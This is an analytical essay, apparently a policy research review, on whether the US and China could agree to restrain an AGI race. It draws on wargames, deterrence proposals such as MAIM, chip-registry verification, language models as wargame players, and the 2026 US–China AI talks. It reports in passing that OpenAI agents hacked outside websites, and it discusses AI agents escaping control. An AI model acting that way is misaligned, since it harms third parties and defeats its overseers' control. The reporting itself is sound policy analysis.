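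From the first round, the China player secretly put large resources into cyber power. China started with 5 points to America's 4, and a lead of three points over everyone for a full round would win the game. He also thought other countries would find it hard to trace a cyber build-up or blame China for it. His dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the effort still brought recurring benefits and eventually a large advantage.

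China spent four points of soft power to publicly express concern about the speed of AI development, and asked the US and Alphabet to share intellectual property and methods in return for responsible behaviour. This was partly a way to improve Chinese AI. It also kept the Americans busy with diplomacy when they might have been looking for signs of the cyber build-up.

The American team started with a modest pledge to put all safety results in the public domain. Over six years of game time, this pledge grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated it. The US would police research on new capabilities at Alphabet, China would do the same at Tencent, and safety research would be public. All the major players agreed to stop most capabilities research.

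The agreement had no arbiter and gave governments no assurances about oversight. It also left out companies that the facilitator controlled, such as Sony and OpenAI, which kept advancing. Alphabet and Tencent spent soft power trying to make the other companies stop, but only partly succeeded. Alphabet's player grew worried that an outsider would reach transformative AI first.

China's player deliberately created another gap in the agreement by leaving out a promise not to hack. The promise was in an early draft and would have lowered China's cyber power by one point. He dropped it when the Americans asked him to post an amended draft quickly. The American negotiator was under pressure to finish before the round ended and signed without noticing.

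At one point the US and China each sank a ship near Taiwan, which halted the AI talks for that round. China backed down and the conflict didn't spread, because the agreement couldn't go forward without peace. The agreement therefore helped contain the conflict even while one party was exploiting it.

Then China's lead in cyber power threatened to win it the game. The US could prevent this if Alphabet researched autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited, so one of the American players told Alphabet that the US would ignore the violation. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, the step before AGI. He had the most talent and had done the most safety research, and reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet. He did the research openly because he hadn't understood how secret actions worked.

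The American player had agreed to a breach involving cyber weapons but suddenly faced one involving AGI. The US had already used both of its policy actions, and he had about two minutes to respond. He thought of sending the army into Alphabet only later.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional forces and used its cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. The player controlling China had considered only anonymous cyberattacks, but chose open force after Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that other countries would condone it.

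Meanwhile, American voters had elected a populist president, largely because of the uproar over the broken agreement. The US team tried to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but the new politics at home made success unlikely, and the dice roll failed. The US then backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI, but the attack had left Alphabet with a single unit of talent, and that roll failed too. The president launched a nuclear attack on Chinese technology companies and cyber forces, which also failed because the coalition had spread its cyber capabilities across many places. China now dominated the world. It spent years validating a system of Comprehensive AI Services, passed the safety roll and established global communist rule, while the US was close to collapse.

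Humanity survived, but the outcome wasn't mutually beneficial. Because the hacking clause had disappeared, China's cyber build-up didn't violate the agreement, at least on paper. An inspector who checked only AI research would have found China in compliance and the US, the treaty's sponsor, in breach. The agreement restricted AI research but not hacking, so the Americans could have kept their promise and still lost. In hindsight, the player who agreed to look the other way thought he should have demanded much more in return for defecting, because another team's victory was better than everyone losing.

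The rules also pushed him towards the breach, since he had only one round to stop China from winning the game through its lead in cyber power. In reality, better hackers don't give a government such a final victory, and its rivals would have more time to respond. He admitted to wavering between playing a plausible American administration and an altruist who had infiltrated one.

The outcome also depended on Alphabet's mistake of disclosing its work, which Gruetzemacher thought was less realistic than hiding it. If the company had kept the project secret, China would have had no reason to attack at that moment. With three units of talent instead of one, Alphabet would have had a 70% chance of success under the usual dice rules. China's player also doubted that real politicians would see so clearly that a company was about to build AGI. The game is therefore poor evidence of who would win,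 though it is still good evidence of how one breach can lead to another.

### When the runner-up attacks

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind attacked the leader, and China's strike on Alphabet was an extreme version of this. Such an attack can enforce an agreement or destroy it, and the attacker may intend both. China's player wanted to stop AGI and also to contain the United States, and Alphabet's breach gave him a justification that America's partners found hard to dispute.

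RAND designed the game Breakwater to study when competitors resort to preventive attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what stabilises or destabilises the competition. In the game, the US or China can attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem to secure a lead as well as to hold the other back. RAND presents what it has learned from early plays of the new game as initial observations and hypotheses, which can suggest why players attack but not yet establish how often they do.

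A simple calculation shows where those causes might lie. Let *w* be the probability that the rival will reach AGI first without an attack, *s* the probability that an attack prevents this, *V* how much worse it is to come second, and *K* the expected cost of attacking, including the war that might follow. A state then gains by attacking if

*w* × *s* × *V* > *K*

If *w* is 80%, *s* is 50% and *V* is 100, an attack is worthwhile when it costs less than 40. When Gruetzemacher told China's player that other countries would condone the use of force, he lowered *K*, the cost of an attack, and the player switched from covert action to an open military attack.

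Beliefs about the first-mover advantage determine *V*, which fits what Predd and colleagues found in *Two Moonshots*. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that this advantage is smaller than people usually assume. War is so competitive that militaries keep adapting, which limits even a perfect intelligence's chances of an easy win. An army that uses AGI also faces many of the difficulties that make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers today. If leaders came to believe this and lowered *V* from 100 to 30, an attack would be worthwhile only at a cost below 12, and they would have less reason for secrecy.

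This argument is more convincing for AGI used as a military tool than for superintelligence. It also depends on the advantage being military. A government that fears AI-driven persuasion or economic dependence could accept everything Perry World House claims about war and still fear coming second.

A country can also make itself harder to attack. If better-protected data centres and backup capacity reduced *s* from 50% to 20%, the threshold in the original example would fall from 40 to 16. This is part of the case for AGI Rideout, a resilience strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose as a way to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace. The strategy also includes preparing to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

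But protection can undermine a treaty if the parties rely on the threat of destruction to enforce it. Plan A calls for each side's new data centres to be easy for the other to destroy, and making the AI industry resilient would weaken that threat. A government might protect its ordinary computing and leave the data centres under the treaty exposed, but its rival would then need to know that the government hadn't moved forbidden work into the protected facilities.

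### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists think the urge to attack could itself prevent a race to dominance. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

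TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a highly advanced AI project threatens other countries because its builder could lose control of the AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate the rest. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting a training run, or by physically damaging the data centre if subtler methods fail. If states expect any attempt to seize supremacy to be sabotaged, they may give up trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this condition, but that keeping it stable would take care, including clear communication about how each side would escalate.

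MAIM doesn't require rivals to trust one another, and it would give the trailing side some leverage, which China lacked in the Optimal China game. But it depends on the threat of sabotage being enough to deter states, so that they rarely have to carry it out. In Root's model, the two states end up sabotaging each other.

In the Singapore game, the threat of sabotage didn't deter Alphabet. China had the means and the will to sabotage an AGI project, but Alphabet didn't know what would provoke it to act. Other companies had continued their capabilities research without consequences, so Alphabet's player was shocked by how fast and hard China hit him. The sabotage did stop Alphabet from building AGI, but it came with a nuclear attack.

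Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They describe it as an analogue of nuclear deterrence in which rivals respond to an aggressive bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Prevention makes it very different from nuclear deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on its judgement of how close a rival is to superintelligence.

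AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Even a fairly good warning system could mislead. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence, and an intelligence agency would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only about 30%. In the calculation above, with *s* at 50% and *V* at 100, an attack would then be worth about 15 points. A government that expects to lose 20 points from a war should ignore the alarm, and a rival who understands this has little reason to fear its threats.

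If the false-alarm rate were 1%, 81% of alarms would be correct and the attack would be worth 40. That would make the threat credible and innocent projects safer. Governments relying on MAIM would therefore still face the verification problem that makes treaties difficult. They would need to know nearly as much about each other's laboratories as the parties to a treaty would.

The threat of sabotage might also speed up the race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that because the winner's advantage could be permanent, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other can deploy its own. Both may understand the danger but fear coming second more. A state that expects sabotage has another reason to hurry or to hide its work.

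*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) answers several critics of MAIM, the proposal introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, and the right measures could turn that impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, since the realistic alternative may be sabotage without agreed limits, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarizes the proposal in four points, the first of which is that superintelligence leads to world domination, but doubts that mutual sabotage would work.

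In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared subjugation, and that the race to superintelligence could create the same fear. He proposes a different approach, based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Assurance means giving a rival reasons to believe that it won't suffer if it holds back, whereas deterrence threatens it with harm if it doesn't. The two can work together, but a threat is only useful to a negotiator if the rival also believes that complying will keep it safe.

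### What inspectors would have to find

Restraint and deterrence both depend on information, and the Singapore Agreement had almost none of the institutions that could provide it. Each government promised to police its own company, but nobody could check whether it did. When the US stopped policing Alphabet, China found out only because Alphabet announced its research.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this kind of domestic oversight as a first stage, in which each state decides how much to monitor its own AI industry beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second stage, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A state that can't see what its own AI industry is doing can't prove that it is complying, even if it is sincere.

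The rivals therefore have to coordinate on oversight too. Each may be willing to open its industry to inspection if the other does, but will keep it closed if it doubts the other will follow. Both industries can then stay closed even though neither state prefers this. RAND recommends registries of computing power, licences, facility audits and compulsory incident reporting, and argues that governments should see these as security measures as well as regulation.

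Large training runs are a natural target for inspectors because they need many specialised chips. Suppose a treaty bans any run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a banned run takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Someone trying to hide the run could spread it over a year and use about 8,000. If better methods later achieve the same result with a tenth of the computing power, 800 chips would be enough for a year-long run. A limit that is easy to verify when governments sign the treaty can become hard to verify a few years later, so the treaty would need a way to lower the threshold.

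A registry would let inspectors select chips at random and check what each has been doing. If a cheat uses a fraction *f* of a country's registered chips, and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they pick at least one involved in the forbidden run is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose the country has a million registered chips.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Chance with 100 checks | Chance with 500 checks |
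|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 8,000 | 55% | 98% |
| 800 | 8% | 33% |

Inspectors could catch a large run in a registered data centre without checking most of the chips, provided that each check is accurate. But they could not catch a run on chips that were never registered, however many checks they made. The parties would need to track chips from the factory onward and look for undeclared data centres in other ways, such as by monitoring electricity demand.

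Checking a chip can also expose secrets, because an inspector who sees exactly what a company is training may learn how to copy it. A government will hesitate to give a rival's inspectors that access. RAND recommends investing in methods that avoid exposing sensitive information, including confidential computing and trusted hardware. Confidential computing protects data in a sealed part of the processor while the data is being used. The hardware can also produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. In principle, a chip could confirm that it had served customers with an approved model, or that a training run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the data.

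Both sides would have to trust the hardware. China might worry that an American-designed chip gave American inspectors more information than it should, and the US might worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with chips after delivery. Inspectors would probably have to combine signed records with physical visits, so that a cheat would have to both falsify the records and deceive the inspectors on site.

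A deal can fail even if inspectors know about every large training run. A laboratory can use many copies of an existing AI system to do research, which may look much like serving customers from outside. To enforce Kokotajlo's proposed limit of 20% of computing power for research and development, inspectors would have to tell these uses apart. Smaller experiments could also produce better methods that make the next forbidden run easier to hide. Stealing a model requires no training run, so a country that holds dangerous weights would have to show that it can protect them without revealing its defences to potential thieves.

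The parties would also have to decide which activities outside AI could make restraint dangerous. In the Singapore game, the danger came from China's growing cyber power. Inspectors can't check every source of national strength, but if one side can gain a decisive advantage in an area the agreement leaves open, the other will have a strong reason to break it. Companies that haven't signed create a similar problem. A government would have to bring every company capable of a forbidden run under the agreement, or show that the remaining ones couldn't get enough chips.

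In RAND's view, whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival with more to lose from transparency. A more open country can't solve the problem just by inspecting itself more thoroughly. It may do better to pay for part of its rival's oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring systems, even though this helps a competitor.

Since inspections deter less as AGI approaches, RAND also wants governments to develop ways to make what a country gets after AGI depend on how it behaved before. A guarantee of autonomy could do this if it applied only to countries that kept the agreement. But the guarantee would have to restrain the likely winner as well as the runner-up, and a winner who had cheated might be able to ignore it. RAND therefore advises building these arrangements early, while the ordinary threat of detection and punishment can still reinforce them.

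## How far the results can be trusted

Exercises are good at finding possibilities, and one game is enough to show that something can happen. Before the Singapore game, a diplomat drafting limits on AI research might not have thought to include a ban on hacking. Anyone who has read about the game probably would, even though much of its story was unrealistic.

To claim that a worried American government makes a deal more likely, one has to know what similar players would have done with an unworried one. The two AI Futures Project runs had opposite results, but if a deal had a 50% chance in both, there would still be a 25% chance of it succeeding in the first and failing in the second. The first turn of Robot Insurgency offers a better comparison, but only of what one side would advise. These games are weak support for claims about which conditions lead to cooperation.

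The games can't be used to estimate how likely real governments are to cooperate. That would require realistic starting positions, players who choose as real leaders would, and a facilitator who knows what those choices would lead to. Even a consistent result is hard to turn into a probability. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team held back a finished system because of imminent safety concerns. If the games were independent and all of them offered that choice, the true rate of holding back could still be as high as 7%. That limit would apply only to people playing this game, and chief executives may behave differently.

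### Who designs, runs and remembers the games

The three people who facilitated the 43 games also helped design Intelligence Rising and write the study about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. A fast game leaves players fewer rounds to build trust, which probably lowers the rate of cooperation. The bias may be small, though, because real progress has been closer to the game's pace than the designers expected.

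Facilitators also influence how well cooperation works. Pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe in these games, but a facilitator judged how much the pause reduced the risk. A facilitator who believes in pauses may give them better outcomes, and players who notice this may cooperate more in later rounds.

The three facilitators regularly exchanged experiences, so their agreement about a pattern is weaker evidence than three independent observations. They filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter of games. Suppose the forms showed an agreement to slow AI development in four of the 17 documented games. The share for all 43 games could then be from 9%, if none of the other games had such an agreement, to 70%, if all of them did.

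Words such as "few" and "usually" make it hard to see how little the games can establish. If "few" meant four agreements and players broke three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true defection rate would run from 19% to 99%.

Memory probably also lowers the reported rate of cooperation, because a nuclear attack is more memorable than two companies quietly sharing safety research. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't facilitated any of the games, tried to aid recall by giving each facilitator a summary of the forms from their own games. The facilitators then separately listed what they had learned and grouped their notes in a joint session. This is a sensible way to collect lessons, but it doesn't produce counts. The forms also included ratings of how strongly eleven themes, such as agreements between states or companies, featured in each game, and publishing those ratings would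 be an easy improvement.

### Who plays

Players who already worry about AI risk should find it easier to agree on limits, and Intelligence Rising attracted many of them. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. The five games at effective altruism conferences probably had an even higher share of worried players. But those players didn't know one another beforehand, which makes trust harder.

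The other 38 games were for existing groups, such as university classes, think tanks and AI companies. Unlike American and Chinese leaders, classmates and colleagues will see each other the next day, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. This also raises the rate of cooperation. But selection can have the opposite effect if one player exploits the others' trust, as China's player did in the Singapore game.

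Most players came from Europe and North America, so Westerners must usually have played the Chinese roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that many players were less comfortable in these roles than in Western ones, and they aren't sure that confident players were more accurate. A Western player might lower the rate of cooperation by portraying Chinese leaders as ruthless, or raise it by giving them her own concerns about AI safety. The second seems more common, since China teams tended to prioritise alignment and were at least as diligent about safety as the American teams. The casting therefore probably makes cooperation look easier than it is.

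The American roles can cause the opposite error. Even US citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and players portrayed newly elected Republican presidents in very different ways. These elections usually disrupted trust and agreements. If players exaggerated the break with the previous president, the games understate how long agreements would last.

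### Premises and stakes

A scenario's starting assumptions can also partly determine its result. The Plan A run started with a worried American government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried government gets a deal 90% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the real government will be worried, the chance of a deal is 22%. Running the Plan A game many times could help to estimate the 90%, but not the 20%. Starting the players in the middle of a race makes a deal less likely, because it removes the years in which they might have built trust.

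Players also have nothing real to lose. They can give up a lead in AI without facing voters, generals or shareholders, so they may sign agreements that a real president would refuse. But they can also break an agreement or start a war without real consequences. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't have. Keeping an agreement often means doing nothing, so this bias probably makes agreements in games less durable.

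### Experts, novices and repeated games

Replacing students with experts wouldn't necessarily make the results more realistic, because experts differ too. In Intelligence Rising, players with a technical background often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. A group of AI engineers might therefore race more than a group of diplomats. League and Dawson list players' backgrounds among the biases that are hard to assess or control.

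Players of Intelligence Rising became more knowledgeable about AI risk between 2020 and 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that games with more knowledgeable players tended to focus on the harder problems of coordination, but they don't compare how often expert and novice groups cooperated. Such a comparison would have to separate the effect of expertise from that of events in those years, such as the release of ChatGPT, which changed how people thought about AI.

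Repeating a game reduces the influence of luck, but luck can still matter after ten games. If players reach a deal in 20% of games, there is an 11% chance that ten games will produce no deals and a 12% chance that they will produce four or more. Two teams of researchers could therefore each run the same exercise ten times and draw opposite conclusions. League and Dawson say that wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, because resources are scarce. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed, which are supposed to work like experiments, also lacked adequate baselines and tests of statistical significance.

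Running more games doesn't remove a bias that all the games share. If every group consists of people who worry about AI risk, a hundred more games will only give a more precise estimate of how such people behave.

### Can language models supply the missing games?

Language models are an attractive substitute for human players because they can play a game many times at little cost. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which language models can act as the players and the adjudicator. In one test, the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed countries dispute a province. Each leader is either a dove, told to avoid war no matter what, or a hawk, told to pursue national goals even if that requires a war. Armed conflict occurred in one of 20 runs with two doves, four of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

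A difference as large as that between four and 14 conflicts would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. One as large as that between one and four would arise by chance about a third of the time, so 20 runs aren't enough to distinguish the first two pairings. The instructions also largely determine the outcome, because they permit the hawks to start a war. Hogan and Brennen themselves caution against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

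In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a closer parallel to an AGI race. They gave language models a game that people had already played in an experiment. In each round, two companies secretly choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5, and the unsafe choice also earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

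The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including its earlier earnings. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, which stays the same throughout a race. A company that makes the same choice in every round can expect the following payoffs:

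| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, a company should choose unsafe development whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, the two fixed strategies form an assurance game. The game therefore resembles the choice governments might face if they feared a catastrophe, though it leaves out negotiation and treaties.

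Pham and colleagues compared the play of 340 people with 60 records from each of seven models. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A researcher who used a model to fill in missing games could therefore get a mostly safe race or a mostly unsafe one, depending on the model. Running GPT-5-nano a thousand times would give a very precise estimate, but it would still be far from the human rate.

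GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas people responded mainly to what their opponent had just done. The models also varied less than people. A statistical method that groups similar sequences of play found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. An exercise in which copies of one model play every team is therefore unlikely to include a player like the one who played China in the Singapore game.

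*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in a different kind of game. A version of Llama 4 reproduced how much groups of people cooperated but not the full variety of their individual decisions. That variety matters more than the average when one person plays China. More capable models may not help, because the studies reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that they tend to become more deterministic. Repeated runs would then show less of the range of what people might do.

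Sensible moves don't prove that a model understands the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They also presented the same game to this model through different stories, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Some of the stories changed its choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Larger models may well do better, but researchers would need to check this before treating their choices as strategy.

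*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game in which models play regulators, developers and users. Users either trust AI systems fully or make their trust depend on how well the regulators do their job. Regulators and developers both tended to defect more when trust was conditional than when it was full, even though conditional trust should give regulators a reason to work harder. This is a hypothesis worth testing on people, but it would be unwise to conclude from it that the public should trust AI companies unconditionally.

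The most heated dispute over model-run wargames concerns nuclear weapons. According to League and Dawson, Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the simulated crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame such results on training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson therefore expected escalation when they had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. But the models avoided war, even after one country got more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that country had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

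League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games also differed from Payne's because players described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They admit they can't tell which difference mattered. Still, their result raises the possibility that some of the racing in Intelligence Rising comes from the game's victory conditions rather than from the players' beliefs about AI. Those conditions give every team a reason to get ahead of the others. Running the game with and without them could test this.

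The wording of a scenario affects some models more than others. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a change of framing raised DeepSeek's average escalation score from about 16 to 24 but left Gemini's at about 13. The direction of the error also varies with the model and the game, so one can't correct for it. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the US and China and found the models significantly more aggressive, while some studies of simpler games found models more cooperative than people.

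Naming a model "China" doesn't make it behave like the Chinese government. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which models play states in a dispute over Greenland, explicitly treats a country's name as a label for the prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses, not to replace research on people. Designers of AGI exercises could use models to look for loopholes in the rules and unclear briefings, and to help decide which conditions are worth testing on human players.

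### A better test

To test whether an American government that fears losing control of AI is more likely to reach a deal, researchers could randomly give each group of players one of two briefings. The president's advisers would put the risk of losing control at 5% in one briefing and 50% in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the starting resources, the negotiating time and the list of dice rolls. Players wouldn't know that another version existed. Each group would play only once, because people who know the story have an advantage.

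The researchers would have to define what counts as a deal before the first game. They might require the American and Chinese teams to accept the same limit by the end of the third round and keep it until the game ends. To measure mutual benefit, they could ask each team to write down privately, before play, which outcomes its character would prefer to an unrestricted race. Someone who didn't know which briefing the group had received would then compare the ending with both lists. This would prevent the researchers from deciding afterwards that a victory for one side had been good for everyone.

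Adjudicators shouldn't know the hypothesis. They should receive the moves in writing and follow a fixed guide to the odds. They also shouldn't advise players privately, as the facilitator did in the Singapore game. A second adjudicator could rule on the same moves independently. Comparing the two sets of rulings would reveal more about the adjudicators than comparing whole games, because one different ruling early in a game can change every later move.

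*Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on a new strategy game, shows several other precautions. Its designers used one set of random starting points for development and kept another for the test. Each pair of opponents played from both sides. If the designers had to rerun a batch, they repeated all of it and reported both results. They also logged each change to the plan and whether they had made it before or after seeing results. Designers of an AGI exercise could develop it with language models and practice groups, then fix the plan before running the human games that count.

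The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If the two briefings led to deals in 20% and 40% of games, researchers would need about 82 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising averaged about 11 games a year, so 164 games would take them almost 15 years. Counting players instead of games wouldn't help, because everyone in a game shares the same outcome.

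A larger effect would take far fewer games to detect. If the rates were 10% and 50%, 20 games of each version would be enough, and that total of 40 is slightly fewer than the facilitators have already run. Researchers could also run more games by shortening the exercise to a single negotiation, but that would leave out the rounds in which players build trust or cheat.

Even a clear result would apply only to the game. To find out whether players choose as governments do, researchers would need to compare them in cases where they know what governments did. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests language models that simulate policymaking this way. It reconstructs the institutions involved from the historical record and scores predictions of who acts, what they do and what follows. Designers of tabletop exercises could disguise a past arms control negotiation and, if nobody recognises it, see whether players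 reach a similar result. This would test how well players represent governments, but it may not show how well they would do so in a race to AGI, because no past negotiation involved a similar prize.

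## Whether the same conditions hold between real states and companies

Five conditions helped players cooperate in the games: a shared belief in the danger, a leading side willing to offer terms, enough time, authority over companies, and means of verification. Events in 2026 allow a rough check on whether these conditions also exist outside the games. That year the American and Chinese governments began official talks about AI, and several companies paused training or held back models.

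### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to an Anthropic announcement on 7 April. The company said its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly.

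The first meeting took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel to notify each other of AI incidents.

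ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. Both governments promise to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on what anyone may build. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", but this is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times'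 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

UDN reported that officials had set the next round of the AI dialogue, a separate event, for 27 November. Reports confirming that it took place are hard to find, so it's too early to call it a success or a failure. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether both sides fear the same thing

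The US and Chinese governments share some fears. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, and AI agents that escape control. In May, Bessent emphasized keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. That gives each government a reason to guard its models, but its laboratories can still race while guarding them. A government has a reason to slow down only if it thinks racing itself adds to the danger.

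Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists. She reports in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, that many on both sides have similar concerns and increasingly see some risks as too large for one country to handle. The talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. But these are the views of specialists, and in the exercises it was usually the person playing the president who had to be convinced.

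Trump's statements are hard to reconcile. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", a remark from the period that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and people had to be careful. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules against particular abuses. He seems to think AI's hazards call for care but are not large enough to justify slowing down.

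The warning incidents of 2026 haven't obviously changed this. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Bessent has also talked about dangerous AI, but he meant Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Participants in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario reasoned similarly.

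Others in the United States have drawn the opposite conclusion. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. If this view spreads, a future president may be more worried than Trump is.

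### What the incident channel could do

Even governments that don't want to slow down could use the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for this reason.

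A call is reassuring only if an attacker would be unlikely to make it. Take the earlier example of an official who should cooperate only if she is more than 75% sure that nobody is directing the AI, and who starts at 60%. Suppose a government that has lost control of its agents would call to say so 90% of the time, and a government that ordered the attack would make the same call as a cover story 30% of the time. The call then raises her confidence to 82%, which is enough. If the attacker would make the call 60% of the time instead, her confidence rises only to 69%, and she should still treat the incident as an attack. The channel would be more useful if the caller also had to hand over evidence that is hard to fake, such as records of what the agents did.

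The governments have not yet published such details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides need to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for a common definition of a serious risk. Settling these questions would be a useful step towards an agreement with limits, because inspectors would need the same definitions.

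### Whether the leader is offering terms

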